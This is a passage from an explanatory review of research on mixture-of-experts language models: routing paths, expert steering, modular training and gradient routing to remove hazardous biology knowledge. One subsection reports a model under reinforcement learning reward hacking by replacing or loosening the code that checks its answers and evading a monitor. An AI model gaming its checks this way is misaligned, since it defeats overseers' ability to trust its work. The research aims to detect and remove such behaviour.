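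Ye and colleagues also grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their path through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas.

To check whether the visible part is responsible, they sorted the tokens in each layer into 32 clusters, once by the visible part, once by the blind part and once by the whole vector. They then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. Samples of ten tokens per group contained an average of 4.3 different tokens when the groups were based on the visible part, 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole vector. The routers therefore seem to respond to something more abstract than a token's identity.

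This isn't evidence that the groups are easier to interpret. At least 95% of all three kinds passed an automated check for interpretability, and a group that contains the same word ten times is easy to describe. The comparison also used clusters rather than real paths. Some of the coherence may come simply from dividing tokens finely, since tokens that stay together through nine divisions must have fairly similar vectors. Replacing each router with random vectors and grouping the tokens again would show how much the trained routers add.

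### Forcing tokens onto a path

If a path carries meaning, forcing a token onto it should change what the model does. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B in *What MoE Routing Controls*. To build a path, they ran example tokens through the model and recorded the most common top-ranked expert in each layer. They then added a fixed bonus to those experts' router scores while the model generated text, and left the router to select the other seven experts in each layer.

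They first moved colons in type annotations onto the path for clock times. The model normally continued with a type, such as "float", but on the new path it mostly wrote digits. The share of digits in its output rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 on random paths. This is good evidence that the choice of experts can change the text. But the examples they show are strings such as "188108824081", not times, so the path may mean something closer to "write digits" than "separate hours from minutes".

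Paths for topics had a weaker effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and measured the probability of English religious words, so that repeating the words used to build the path wouldn't count as an effect. The probability rose to 0.83%, about seven times as high as with a random path. A money path also raised the probability of money words, but these words made up about 1% of the generated text, no more than with a random path.

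One explanation is that a digit makes another digit more likely. Forcing only the first generated token onto the clock-time path raised the digit share to 0.21, and forcing the first four raised it to 0.60. A religious word may not make more religious words likely in the same way. The researchers didn't test this directly for topics.

Many topics didn't respond reliably even in their probabilities. Of nine topics, religion and money had strong effects and law a weak one. Promoting the nature path made religious words more likely and nature words less likely. The results also varied among models:

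| Model | Experts picked per token | Probability of religious words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 7.1 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3.2 times |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.2 times |

Athmaram and colleagues describe the DeepSeek result as showing no effect. They suspect that DeepSeek's always-active shared experts leave no single expert with enough influence over a topic. The models also differ in size and training data, so this explanation is only a guess.

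The bonus gives an expert about 96% of the weight, which is more than the model normally gives any expert. A first-choice expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B usually has about 42%. At a weight of 42% before a final rescaling, the religion experts still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At an equal share of one eighth, the effect disappeared. Random experts didn't raise the probability at any weight tested, so it does matter which expert runs.

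It is less clear that the sequence matters. On average, 64% of a topic's words had the same first-choice expert in a given layer. If the layers were independent, fewer than one word in 1,000 would follow the full path through the 16 steered layers, so the "religion path" is a composite that perhaps no real token follows. Removing one expert that the model had selected without steering didn't reliably harm the expected concept more than removing a comparable expert, and nobody has yet removed a whole path. These experiments show that a set of experts can steer the output, but not that the model normally depends on the path to represent the concept.

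### Can a path be read one expert at a time?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested how well the combined effect of experts on a path can be estimated by adding up their individual effects in two recent models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4. They replaced active experts in up to three layers and measured how much each replacement changed the model's preference between two answers. They then looked for the five most influential of 32 combinations of two or three replacements.

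Adding up the separately measured effects identified 69% of the top five for Qwen3.6 and 77% for Gemma4. One reason for the misses is that replacing an expert can change which experts later routers select. When Xu and colleagues held those later selections fixed, a method based on gradients (how the output responds to small changes) predicted the effects almost perfectly.

Yet the combinations chosen by simple addition had at least 90% of the total effect of the best possible five. Holding later choices fixed also preserved more than 90% of the average effect size. So reading a path one expert at a time is a reasonable approximation for small changes like these. Experts could interact much more when sixteen are changed at once, as in the religion experiment.

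### Too many paths to inspect

A token passing through nine layers with 128 experts each can take 128⁹ possible paths, or about 9 × 10¹⁸, counting only the first-choice expert in each layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight experts per layer for each token. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128, which gives roughly 10¹⁰⁹ possible paths through nine layers. Ye and colleagues grouped paths in gpt-oss-20b, which has only 32 experts per layer, but 32⁹ is still about 35 trillion.

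Most possible paths may never occur, so the number in use matters more than the number possible. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) counted the paths used in a small model with 24 layers of 16 experts. About 7.18 million tokens took 6,263,708 different first-choice paths. At least 85% of those paths must have occurred exactly once, because each of the others accounts for at least two tokens.

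Gu and colleagues point out that the tokens used a tiny fraction of the 10²⁹ possible paths, and that some common paths specialised in punctuation, names or verbs of speech. But a person can't generalise from a path that occurs only once. More tokens would share each path if paths were shorter, but the paths would also be less precise. Ye and colleagues don't report what share of all tokens their coherent groups cover, so these groups could be a minority of paths that happen to be common enough to study.

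Paths also make poor modules because they share experts. In the nine-layer example, each expert lies on 128⁸ possible paths, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, so changing an expert to correct one path could affect all the others that use it. Paths can help a person group tokens that the model treats as similar, and unlike the latents of a sparse autoencoder, they require no second network. But knowing a token's path isn't enough to know what the experts along it compute.

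A model might perform about as well with far fewer paths. Gu and colleagues trained a version of their small model in which neighbouring layers share a router. After 1.25% of the training, they restricted it to its 500 most common paths. Its average score on eight tests was 48.9%, compared with 48.7% without the restriction. With 100 paths it scored 48.2%, and with ten it scored 46.2%. Five hundred paths are still more to describe than the model's 384 experts, but a person could read 500 descriptions. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether such descriptions would be accurate.

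## Can part of a model be used, removed or replaced on its own?

Someone could use an expert as a module without being able to describe what it does. If the experts in a language model worked independently of one another, a developer could load only those for one subject onto a small computer, retrain them separately, or delete dangerous knowledge before releasing the model. Standard MoEs do badly on this test of independence, but several recent training methods produce parts that do much better.

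### Keeping a quarter of the experts

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard MoE and tried to run it on a fraction of its experts. The model has 128 experts per layer and runs eight on each token. For each subject area in MMLU, such as physics or law, they ran sample questions through the model and ranked each layer's experts by average router probability. They then deleted all but the highest-ranked. Keeping 32 experts per layer, a quarter of the total, lowered the MMLU score by about 10 percentage points, and keeping 16 lowered it by about 15.

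Losing 10 points removes more than half of the model's advantage over guessing, since the complete model gets 42.4% of MMLU questions right and guessing gets 25%. A more elaborate way of choosing experts helped when many of them remained, but scores still fell sharply for small subsets.

This is probably because this model's experts specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation. Text on every subject contains those, so answering a physics question uses most of the model.

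### One pool of experts per document

EMO is an MoE whose training encourages text on the same subject to use the same experts. Nobody has to label the subjects. Most documents have one subject, so it is enough to make all the tokens in a document share a limited pool of experts. In each layer, training works like this:

1. The router gives every token a probability for each expert, as usual.
2. The probabilities are averages over the whole document at this stage, and the d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
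3. The router sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.
4. Each token goes to its highest-ranked experts within the pool.

The table shows a made-up document of three tokens, with four experts, a pool of two and one expert per token.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Normal choice | Choice within the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
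| virus | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| infects | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.10 | | |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. In a standard MoE, "the" would go to expert 3, which might handle articles in all kinds of text. Within this pool, the probabilities for "the" become 0.75 for expert 1 and 0.25 for expert 2, so expert 1 has to learn to process "the" in medical documents. This makes the pool less dependent on experts outside it, but other pools may have to learn the same thing. EMO also has one shared expert, which probably reduces the duplication.

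The size of the pool mattered during training, which picks it at random for each document, from eight experts up to all 127 that the router can choose. In trial runs, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all of them. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% and 38.1%, respectively.

The other was load balancing. Balancing within small batches conflicts with the pool, which Wang and colleagues found made training unstable. They solved this by balancing over a much larger batch, as Qiu and colleagues had proposed.

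The main EMO model has 1 billion active parameters and 14 billion in total, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. It gets 42.8% on MMLU with all its experts, 41.4% with a quarter of them and 39.9% with an eighth. It therefore loses about 1 point with a quarter of its experts and 3 with an eighth, while a standard MoE with the same architecture and training data loses about 10 and 15. A single prompt containing a few worked examples can be enough to choose the experts for a subject.

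Wang and colleagues describe the complete EMO model as matching the standard one. Its scores are in fact slightly lower on four of five sets of tests:

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The standard MoE did better on the same four when both models had trained on only 130 billion tokens, so its advantage is probably real, if small.

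The results for subsets also exclude MMLU's "other" category, which collects questions that fit no particular subject. On these questions, small subsets of EMO did worse than small models trained from scratch, although they matched or beat such models elsewhere. This would be expected if the experts specialize in different subjects, but it means a subset is useful only to someone who knows in advance what kind of questions it will get.

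### From prepositions to topics

Wang and colleagues sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters, based on which experts the tokens used, to see what the experts had specialised in. In the standard MoE, the clusters had labels such as "prepositions" and "definite articles", and a single document's tokens were spread over many clusters. In EMO, the labels included health, US politics and film reviews, and most of a document's tokens fell into one cluster.

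Part of this follows from the training rule, which forces the tokens of a document to share experts. The rule doesn't force two documents about health to share experts, so comparisons between documents are more informative. Across 20 million web documents sorted into 24 topics, most pairs of topics had fairly similar expert use in the standard MoE (above 0.6, where 1 means identical proportions). In EMO, the similarity was usually below 0.4, especially in later layers. In the early layers of both models, expert use varied little by topic.

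A module should also be replaceable. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-expert subset on its own, then put the changed experts back into the complete model. The complete model improved, but not to the level of the subset running alone, possibly because the router could again send tokens to the other 96, unchanged experts. A full version of Parnas's test would also check that performance on every other subject stays the same.

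Developers may be able to get some of these benefits without training a model from scratch. Wang and colleagues took a finished standard MoE and trained it with the pool rule for a final 50 billion tokens. With a quarter of its experts, it scored 38.8% on MMLU, which is worse than EMO's 41.4% but much better than the standard model.

### Assigning the subjects by hand

Earlier methods decided the division in advance. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) copied one starting model and trained each copy separately on its own domain, such as code or mathematics. They then merged the copies into an MoE, using each copy's feed-forward layers as experts and averaging the other parameters across the copies. Finally, they trained the merged model so that its router learned to choose among the experts. Training the copies separately is efficient because the computers hardly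 need to communicate. But after the merger, each expert works with averaged attention layers instead of the ones it was trained with, so the original modules are not kept fully intact.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) also trains experts on predefined domains and merges them. Wang and colleagues accept that this makes parts of a model usable alone, but object that it requires domain labels for the training data, fixes the list of domains in advance and limits overall performance. The last point is supported by Falke and colleagues' routing testbed, where forcing every token to be routed by language gave worse results than free routing.

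*ModuleFormer* (2023) needed no labels. Its router selects attention heads as well as feed-forward experts, and its training objective strengthens the statistical link between tokens and experts. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, it did no better than a standard MoE and deteriorated badly with less than 40% of its experts. They were assessing a rival to their own method, but they say the original paper's results show the same weakness. Together with EMO's results, this suggests that tying tokens to experts isn't enough, and that the same few experts must be able to handle a whole document.

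### Deciding which parameters learn from which data

Showing that removing part of a model deletes a capability takes stronger evidence than showing that the part can be used on its own. EMO shows that a quarter of a model can be enough to answer biology questions, but the other three quarters may also contain knowledge of biology. The networks of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice, and a language model could similarly keep a second copy of what someone is trying to delete.

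Gradient routing tries to provide it by controlling where a network learns. After each piece of text, ordinary training calculates a gradient, which gives the change to every parameter that would reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies this by a mask that depends on the text. In its simplest form,

change in parameter = −η × m × gradient

where η is the learning rate, and m is 1 if this text may change this parameter and 0 if it may not. If text about viruses can change only 80 chosen neurons, much of what the model learns from it should end up there, and a developer can delete those neurons after training.

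In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A new decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

The separation was less clean in their largest test, which used a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the model depended on them. A short round of fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the general damage. After further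 training on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 above it on web text. The difference was about as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the method removed more than the model's knowledge of those words.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant called selective gradient masking. Cloud and colleagues' original method blocked gradients as they passed backwards through the network, which also changed the gradients of earlier layers. Selective gradient masking calculates all gradients normally, then sets the unwanted ones to zero. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology.

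| Training text | Parameters that run | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| A tenth of the other articles | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| The remaining articles | All | All |

The training in the second row teaches the model to work without its biology parameters, which Cloud and colleagues' virology model was never trained to do. After those parameters were deleted, the model was worse at biology than models of the same general ability trained without the biology articles. One reason is that articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Training needed about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

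### Does removed knowledge stay removed?

A model can fail a biology test and still contain the biology. RMU, a standard method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject, scrambles the model's internal vectors for text on that subject, and a little further training often undoes this. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text each of their models needed to return to the level of a normally trained one:

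| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

By this measure, deleting the reserved parameters was about as thorough as never teaching the subject.

Gradient routing also works well when some labels are missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues reserved parameters for Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted those parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled total. The usual explanation, called absorption, is that once the reserved parameters are good at Spanish, they reduce the error on unlabelled Spanish too, which leaves less error for the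 other parameters to learn from. In support of this, Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than English text did.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. Beside each feed-forward layer they placed four small extra ones, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The layer's output is

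output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ is a module and mᵢ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if it is off. The equation resembles an MoE layer, but there is no router. During training, the label on the text decides which module runs, and afterwards a person decides. Four switches give 16 versions of the model from one training run, and leaving several modules on together didn't reduce performance.

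The compute ratio is the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss. With labels on only half of the data, the modular model's ratio for switched-off subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained with the labelled text filtered out. The ratio can be as high as 0.60 after an ability is removed because much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which any model can learn from other text. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, and the modular models stayed close to filtered ones.

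When the labels were complete, though, Roland and colleagues got similar results by training on general text first and then fitting a small add-on for each subject. So the routing matters mainly when labels are missing or when someone wants to combine modules. Anthropic, the AI company that collaborated on the work, says it has not applied the method to its Claude models or tested it at the scale of leading models. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

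### Adding removable experts to a finished model

All of these methods require control over the original training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead started from three already trained MoEs with 26 to 35 billion parameters. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from those the router most favoured for hazardous text relative to general text. In further training, hazardous text updated only the new experts, and the model processed general text without them. They then deleted the new experts and used a light round of RMU to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remained.

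In Qwen3.5, this lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. Putting the deleted experts back raised it to 80.8%, which is strong evidence that they contained the knowledge. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Jin and colleagues report a loss of less than 3 points, but they compare the public version with their own modified model instead of the original. Across the three models, biology and health questions accounted for most of the fall in MMLU scores, although they make up only 15% of the test.

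The results for another model, Intern-S2, show the problem of duplicates. Deleting the new experts lowered its hazardous-biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU clean-up then lowered it to 29.6%. When Jin and colleagues returned the new experts to the cleaned model, it scored 61.9%. With either set of experts alone, the model could therefore answer most of the questions it could answer with both. The new experts still mattered, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts had almost no effect.

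Further training on 250 million tokens of general instructions raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a version treated only with RMU went from 44.1% to 78.3%. The two tests differed slightly because Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back into the first model before this training, so that those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge, and deleted them again afterwards. This suits a developer who is still improving a model before release. Someone who downloads the public version wouldn't have those experts, so their copy might relearn hazardous knowledge faster.

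### Removing behaviour instead of knowledge

Gradient routing can also target unwanted behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model in reinforcement learning finds a way to earn reward without doing the task. Developers can penalise the reward hacking that a monitor detects, but this may teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead added two sets of neurons to a model. They let any attempt at the task that the monitor flagged change only the second set, which they deleted after training.

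The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model that had to solve arithmetic puzzles and also return the code that checks its answers. The monitor detected only one of the three ways the model could cheat, which was to replace the check with one that always passes. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the check and learned to remove a rule from it instead, on about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once the second set of neurons was deleted, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The routing was essential, because when both sets of neurons learned from everything, deleting the second set still left about 22% cheating.

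Ward and colleagues also warn that useful skills may end up in the neurons due for deletion, and that cheating survives if the undetected kinds have too little in common with the detected ones. Their evidence for absorption is weak. In small exploratory experiments, they did not find the clear difference in gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. Nobody can yet say with confidence, therefore, when unlabelled cases will end up in the right place.

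### A known place with unknown contents

Independently removable parts are somewhat easier to understand because each has a name. But a name like "virology" only indicates which text was allowed to change a module, not how the module works. Roland and colleagues state that their method doesn't constrain the representations inside a module, so its neurons could be as polysemantic as any others. Cloud and colleagues think safety doesn't require fully understanding a network, and that it might be enough to control where a few critical abilities are located.

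A module's name can also be too narrow for its contents. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This helps with removal, since a developer needs to label only some of the relevant text, but it makes the model less legible because a module can contain things its label doesn't mention.

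Ablating a module can test whether its label is accurate. When Roland and colleagues switched a module off, the extra error was concentrated on a few tokens specific to the module's subject. This is evidence that the label describes what the module is for, at least on the text they tested.

EMO's pools are less precisely defined, but knowing which experts handle health still narrows a search to a quarter of the experts in each layer. That leaves billions of parameters to explain. The individual experts may be harder to describe than those of a standard MoE, because a pool that has to work alone must also handle grammar and punctuation. In the example above, expert 1 processes both "virus" and "the".

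A developer who wants to release a model without virology knowledge can delete the virology module and test what is left, without examining the module itself. They would have to examine its contents if they wanted to keep it and confirm that it contains nothing except virology.

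## Can experts be designed to be readable, and at what cost?

Training can confine a subject to a known part of a model, but that part may still be unreadable. Several research groups have therefore changed the experts themselves. Some make the experts so small and numerous that none should have to cover several subjects. Others limit how many neurons an expert uses, or where in the residual stream it can write.

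### 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts

The smallest possible expert is a single neuron. In *Mixture of A Million Experts*, He (2024) built a layer with 1,048,576 of them. The design, called parameter-efficient expert retrieval (PEER), was meant to make models more efficient, not more readable. Scoring a million experts separately for every token would be slow, so PEER splits a query vector into two halves and compares each half with 1,024 short keys. Each expert has its own pair of keys, and its score is the sum of the two comparisons. Keeping the 16 best keys for each half leaves 256 pairs, which always include the 16 best experts. With the same training compute, a model with one PEER layer reached a perplexity of 16.45 on web text, compared with 17.12 for a standard MoE and 18.31 for a dense model.

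A million experts take up a lot of memory. In a model with a stream width of 2,048, they need about 4.3 billion parameters per layer. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, avoided this by assembling experts from interchangeable halves. In one version, the first half of an expert turns the stream vector into a few neuron activations, and the second half turns those activations into an output. Leaving out small constant terms,

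Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx)

where Uᵢ is one of 512 first halves, Vⱼ is one of 512 second halves, and σ is a variant of ReLU. Any first half can combine with any second half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each half has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights:

- Storing the 1,024 halves takes 33.6 million weights per layer.
- Storing 262,144 complete experts would take 17.2 billion.

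The saving makes the experts less independent. Each one shares its first half with 511 others and its second half with another 511, so retraining one expert changes 1,022 more. The router can't choose experts freely either. If it picks first halves 3 and 7 and second halves 5 and 9, all four combinations run. It can't run only (3, 5) and (7, 9).

Monet also doesn't save computation, which is the usual reason for building an MoE. It computes every half on every token before applying the router's weights, because selective computation is impractical with so many experts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needed about 8% more computation than the dense model Park and colleagues trained for comparison.

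The Monet paper reports on three pairs of models, with each model trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks for the better version of Monet, which splits each expert lengthwise.

| Parameters: dense, Monet | No examples in the prompt: dense, Monet | Five examples: dense, Monet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 billion, 0.85 billion | 46.3%, 45.3% | 49.2%, 48.5% |
| 1.3 billion, 1.4 billion | 48.4%, 47.8% | 51.8%, 51.0% |
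| 3.8 billion, 4.1 billion | 52.0%, 51.1% | 56.7%, 55.0% |

Monet always scored lower, by 0.6 to 1.7 points, although it had slightly more parameters. The gap shows no sign of closing as the models grow.

### Removing subjects, languages and toxicity

To test whether Monet's experts specialise, Park and colleagues sorted MMLU's questions into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if the router was at least twice as likely to use it for that subject as for any other. They then switched off all the experts for one subject at a time. No expert in OLMoE met the twofold threshold.

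When the researchers removed Monet's experts for one subject at a time, its score fell by an average of 2.7 points on that subject and 0.2 points on the others, across 14 subjects. When they suppressed subject-specific neurons in a dense model, the falls were 2.2 and 1.1 points. Monet's removal was clearly more precise, though part of the difference may be because they removed an average of 2.2% of Monet's experts but 6% of the dense model's neurons.

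The removal was also partial. A Monet model of this size answers about 35% of MMLU questions correctly, and guessing gets 25%, so a drop of 2.7 points leaves about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The drops ranged from 5.5 points for chemistry to 0.4 for the "other" category. Some subjects have few questions, which makes their results less precise. Engineering has 145, so its drop of 4.1 points amounts to six questions.

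The effects were much larger for programming languages. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and measured the share of problems it could solve within 100 attempts.

| Experts removed | Change in that language | Average change in five others |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 points | −1.1 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
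| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

Without its Python experts, the model answered one Python exercise with shell commands for starting a web server. Removing one language's experts could also hurt performance in another, which the averages obscure. For example, removing the Java experts lowered the Python score by 5.3 points. Removing more experts did not reliably cause a larger drop. JavaScript had about 11% of all experts, but its score fell the least when they were removed, while Python had under 4% and its score fell the most.

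For toxicity, they removed the experts whose router scores correlated most with toxic output. On provocative prompts, removing 4.1% of experts lowered the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 93% to 77%, with no change in the average benchmark score. Removing 14.4% lowered the chance to 56% but also lowered the average benchmark score by 1.1 points. These tests were run immediately after the removal, so they don't measure how easily further training would restore what the model lost, which Shilov and colleagues did measure for biology.

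There is much less evidence that a person can describe individual experts. Park and colleagues list tokens with high router scores, such as names of US states for one expert and "Bayesian" for another, but acknowledge that they have no quantitative test of the experts' descriptions. When they asked the model to describe an expert that responds to "cartilage", it produced four definitions, including "a thin, flexible, and protective membrane", and none mentioned cartilage. So the name "mixture of monosemantic experts" describes a goal more than a measured property.

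### Wide layers with few active neurons

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) changed the neurons inside the experts instead. They first trained small dense models to predict chess games written as text. Because the exact board position is known, researchers can check whether a neuron tracks a fact about it. To compute a coverage score, they found the neuron that best predicted each fact and averaged the F1 scores. Wider layers scored higher. A model with 16 neurons per stream dimension reached 0.53, while an SAE trained on a model with four per dimension reached 0.45, with a similar total number of parameters.

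MoE layers provide this width with little compute. Listing the neurons of all the experts side by side gives one very wide layer in which most entries are zero, because most experts don't run. The neurons inside a running expert can still nearly all be active, so the researchers used ReLU in the experts of their design, MoE-X. This lowered the average number of non-zero neurons from about 4,091 to 166. That count exaggerates the change, because the usual function, GELU, turns most negative inputs into small numbers rather than exact zeros.

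MoE-X also sends each token to the experts that should have the fewest active neurons. Computing every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number. It treats each expert's weights as random draws from normal distributions. The input to one of that expert's neurons then has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that the router can calculate cheaply from the token's vector, and

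expected number of active neurons = D × Φ(μ/σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a value. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, μ/σ = −1 predicts 325 active neurons and μ/σ = −2 predicts 47. The router would prefer the expert with 47.

On chess, Yang and colleagues compared designs with the same number of active parameters. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

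| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All six models predicted moves about equally well. MoE-X hardly improved on the coverage of a standard MoE, and nearly all of its gain in reconstruction came from ReLU. ReLU with ordinary routing scored 0.829 on reconstruction, while routing by expected sparsity without ReLU scored only 0.740. But ReLU made the dense model slightly worse on both measures, so having fewer active neurons doesn't automatically make them more readable. The coverage score also gives MoEs more chances to find a good match, because it picks the best neuron for each fact from 16,384 in the standard MoE and MoE-X but from only 4,096 in the dense model. The probing comparison by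 Herbst and colleagues has a similar imbalance.

PEER and Monet scored below an ordinary dense model on reconstruction and coverage, despite having by far the most experts. Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the paired keys, which prevent experts from being chosen independently. They didn't test this, and they were evaluating rivals to their own method on a small chess model. Still, the result suggests that having more experts isn't enough to make them readable.

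They also trained language models in two sizes. The perplexities are for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Model | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 22.83 | 17.19 |
| Standard MoE | 18.36 | 15.43 |
| MoE-X | 19.42 | 14.78 |

MoE-X beat the dense models, but it used about 1.5 times as many active parameters (180 million versus 124 million in the small size). It did slightly worse than a standard MoE in the small size and about as well in the medium size across four datasets.

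A language model tested readability by labeling 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, then using the labels to predict which texts activated them. The texts covered the full range of activation strengths, which makes this a better test than one using only the strongest activations. The small MoE-X matched an SAE trained on the small dense model. The medium MoE-X surpassed that SAE, but it is also a larger model than the one the SAE was trained on.

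Inserting the SAE into the small dense model raised its perplexity from 22.83 to 31.60, which Yang and colleagues cite as a disadvantage of SAEs. In a similar comparison by Park and colleagues, SAEs lowered the average score of Google's Gemma 2 from 57.1% to between 33.7% and 47.3%. Performance drops this way only if the model runs on the SAE's output. Someone who uses an SAE just to read activations leaves the model unchanged, although what they read is still incomplete.

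### One direction in and one direction out

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, returned to experts with a single neuron, which they call rank-one experts. Such an expert computes

E(x) = v × SiLU(u · x)

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It detects one direction, u, and writes along one direction, v. In a companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, they call such experts monosemantic by construction.

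In this sense, every neuron in a simple dense layer is also monosemantic, because it has one input direction and one output direction, but neither direction necessarily stands for a single concept. When they inspected the ten words most promoted by each of the 8,192 experts' output directions, they found that about 15% of the experts were clear specialists, such as one for "London, Paris, Berlin, Rome". Another 8% seemed to turn one kind of word into another, such as verb stems into suffixes, and 12% promoted very common tokens and junk. The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic.

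Their router is meant to be readable as well. It places each token and each expert at a point in a 64-dimensional space and picks the experts in the directions closest to the token's, so a person can see which experts are neighbours without running any text. The companion paper tests whether the word lists predict what the experts do:

- Steering: moving tokens towards the expert for words about time made such words more likely on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. For a geographic expert, the median increase was 56%.
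- Suppression: blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking an expert for numbers or for connectives such as "moreover" did almost nothing, mostly because the router rarely chose it on the test prompts.
- Rewriting: replacing the geographic expert's output direction lowered the probability of place names by 46% and had no effect on unrelated prompts.

The suppression test has a weak control. Blocking random experts had no effect, but at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run on a token, so a random expert would usually have been idle. Blocking other experts that were running would be a fairer comparison. The rewriting test is better evidence, since it changed what one expert writes and the output changed accordingly. Steering also worked in a model with an ordinary router, so experts can be controlled without the geometric layout, though the layout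 makes them easier to find.

The routing layout made little difference to quality. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained five versions, some choosing 12 experts at once and others choosing four experts three times in a row. Over 15 runs, perplexity stayed between 33.93 and 34.72. It was 35.03 with fixed random routing and 32.76 with an ordinary router that had about five times as many routing parameters.

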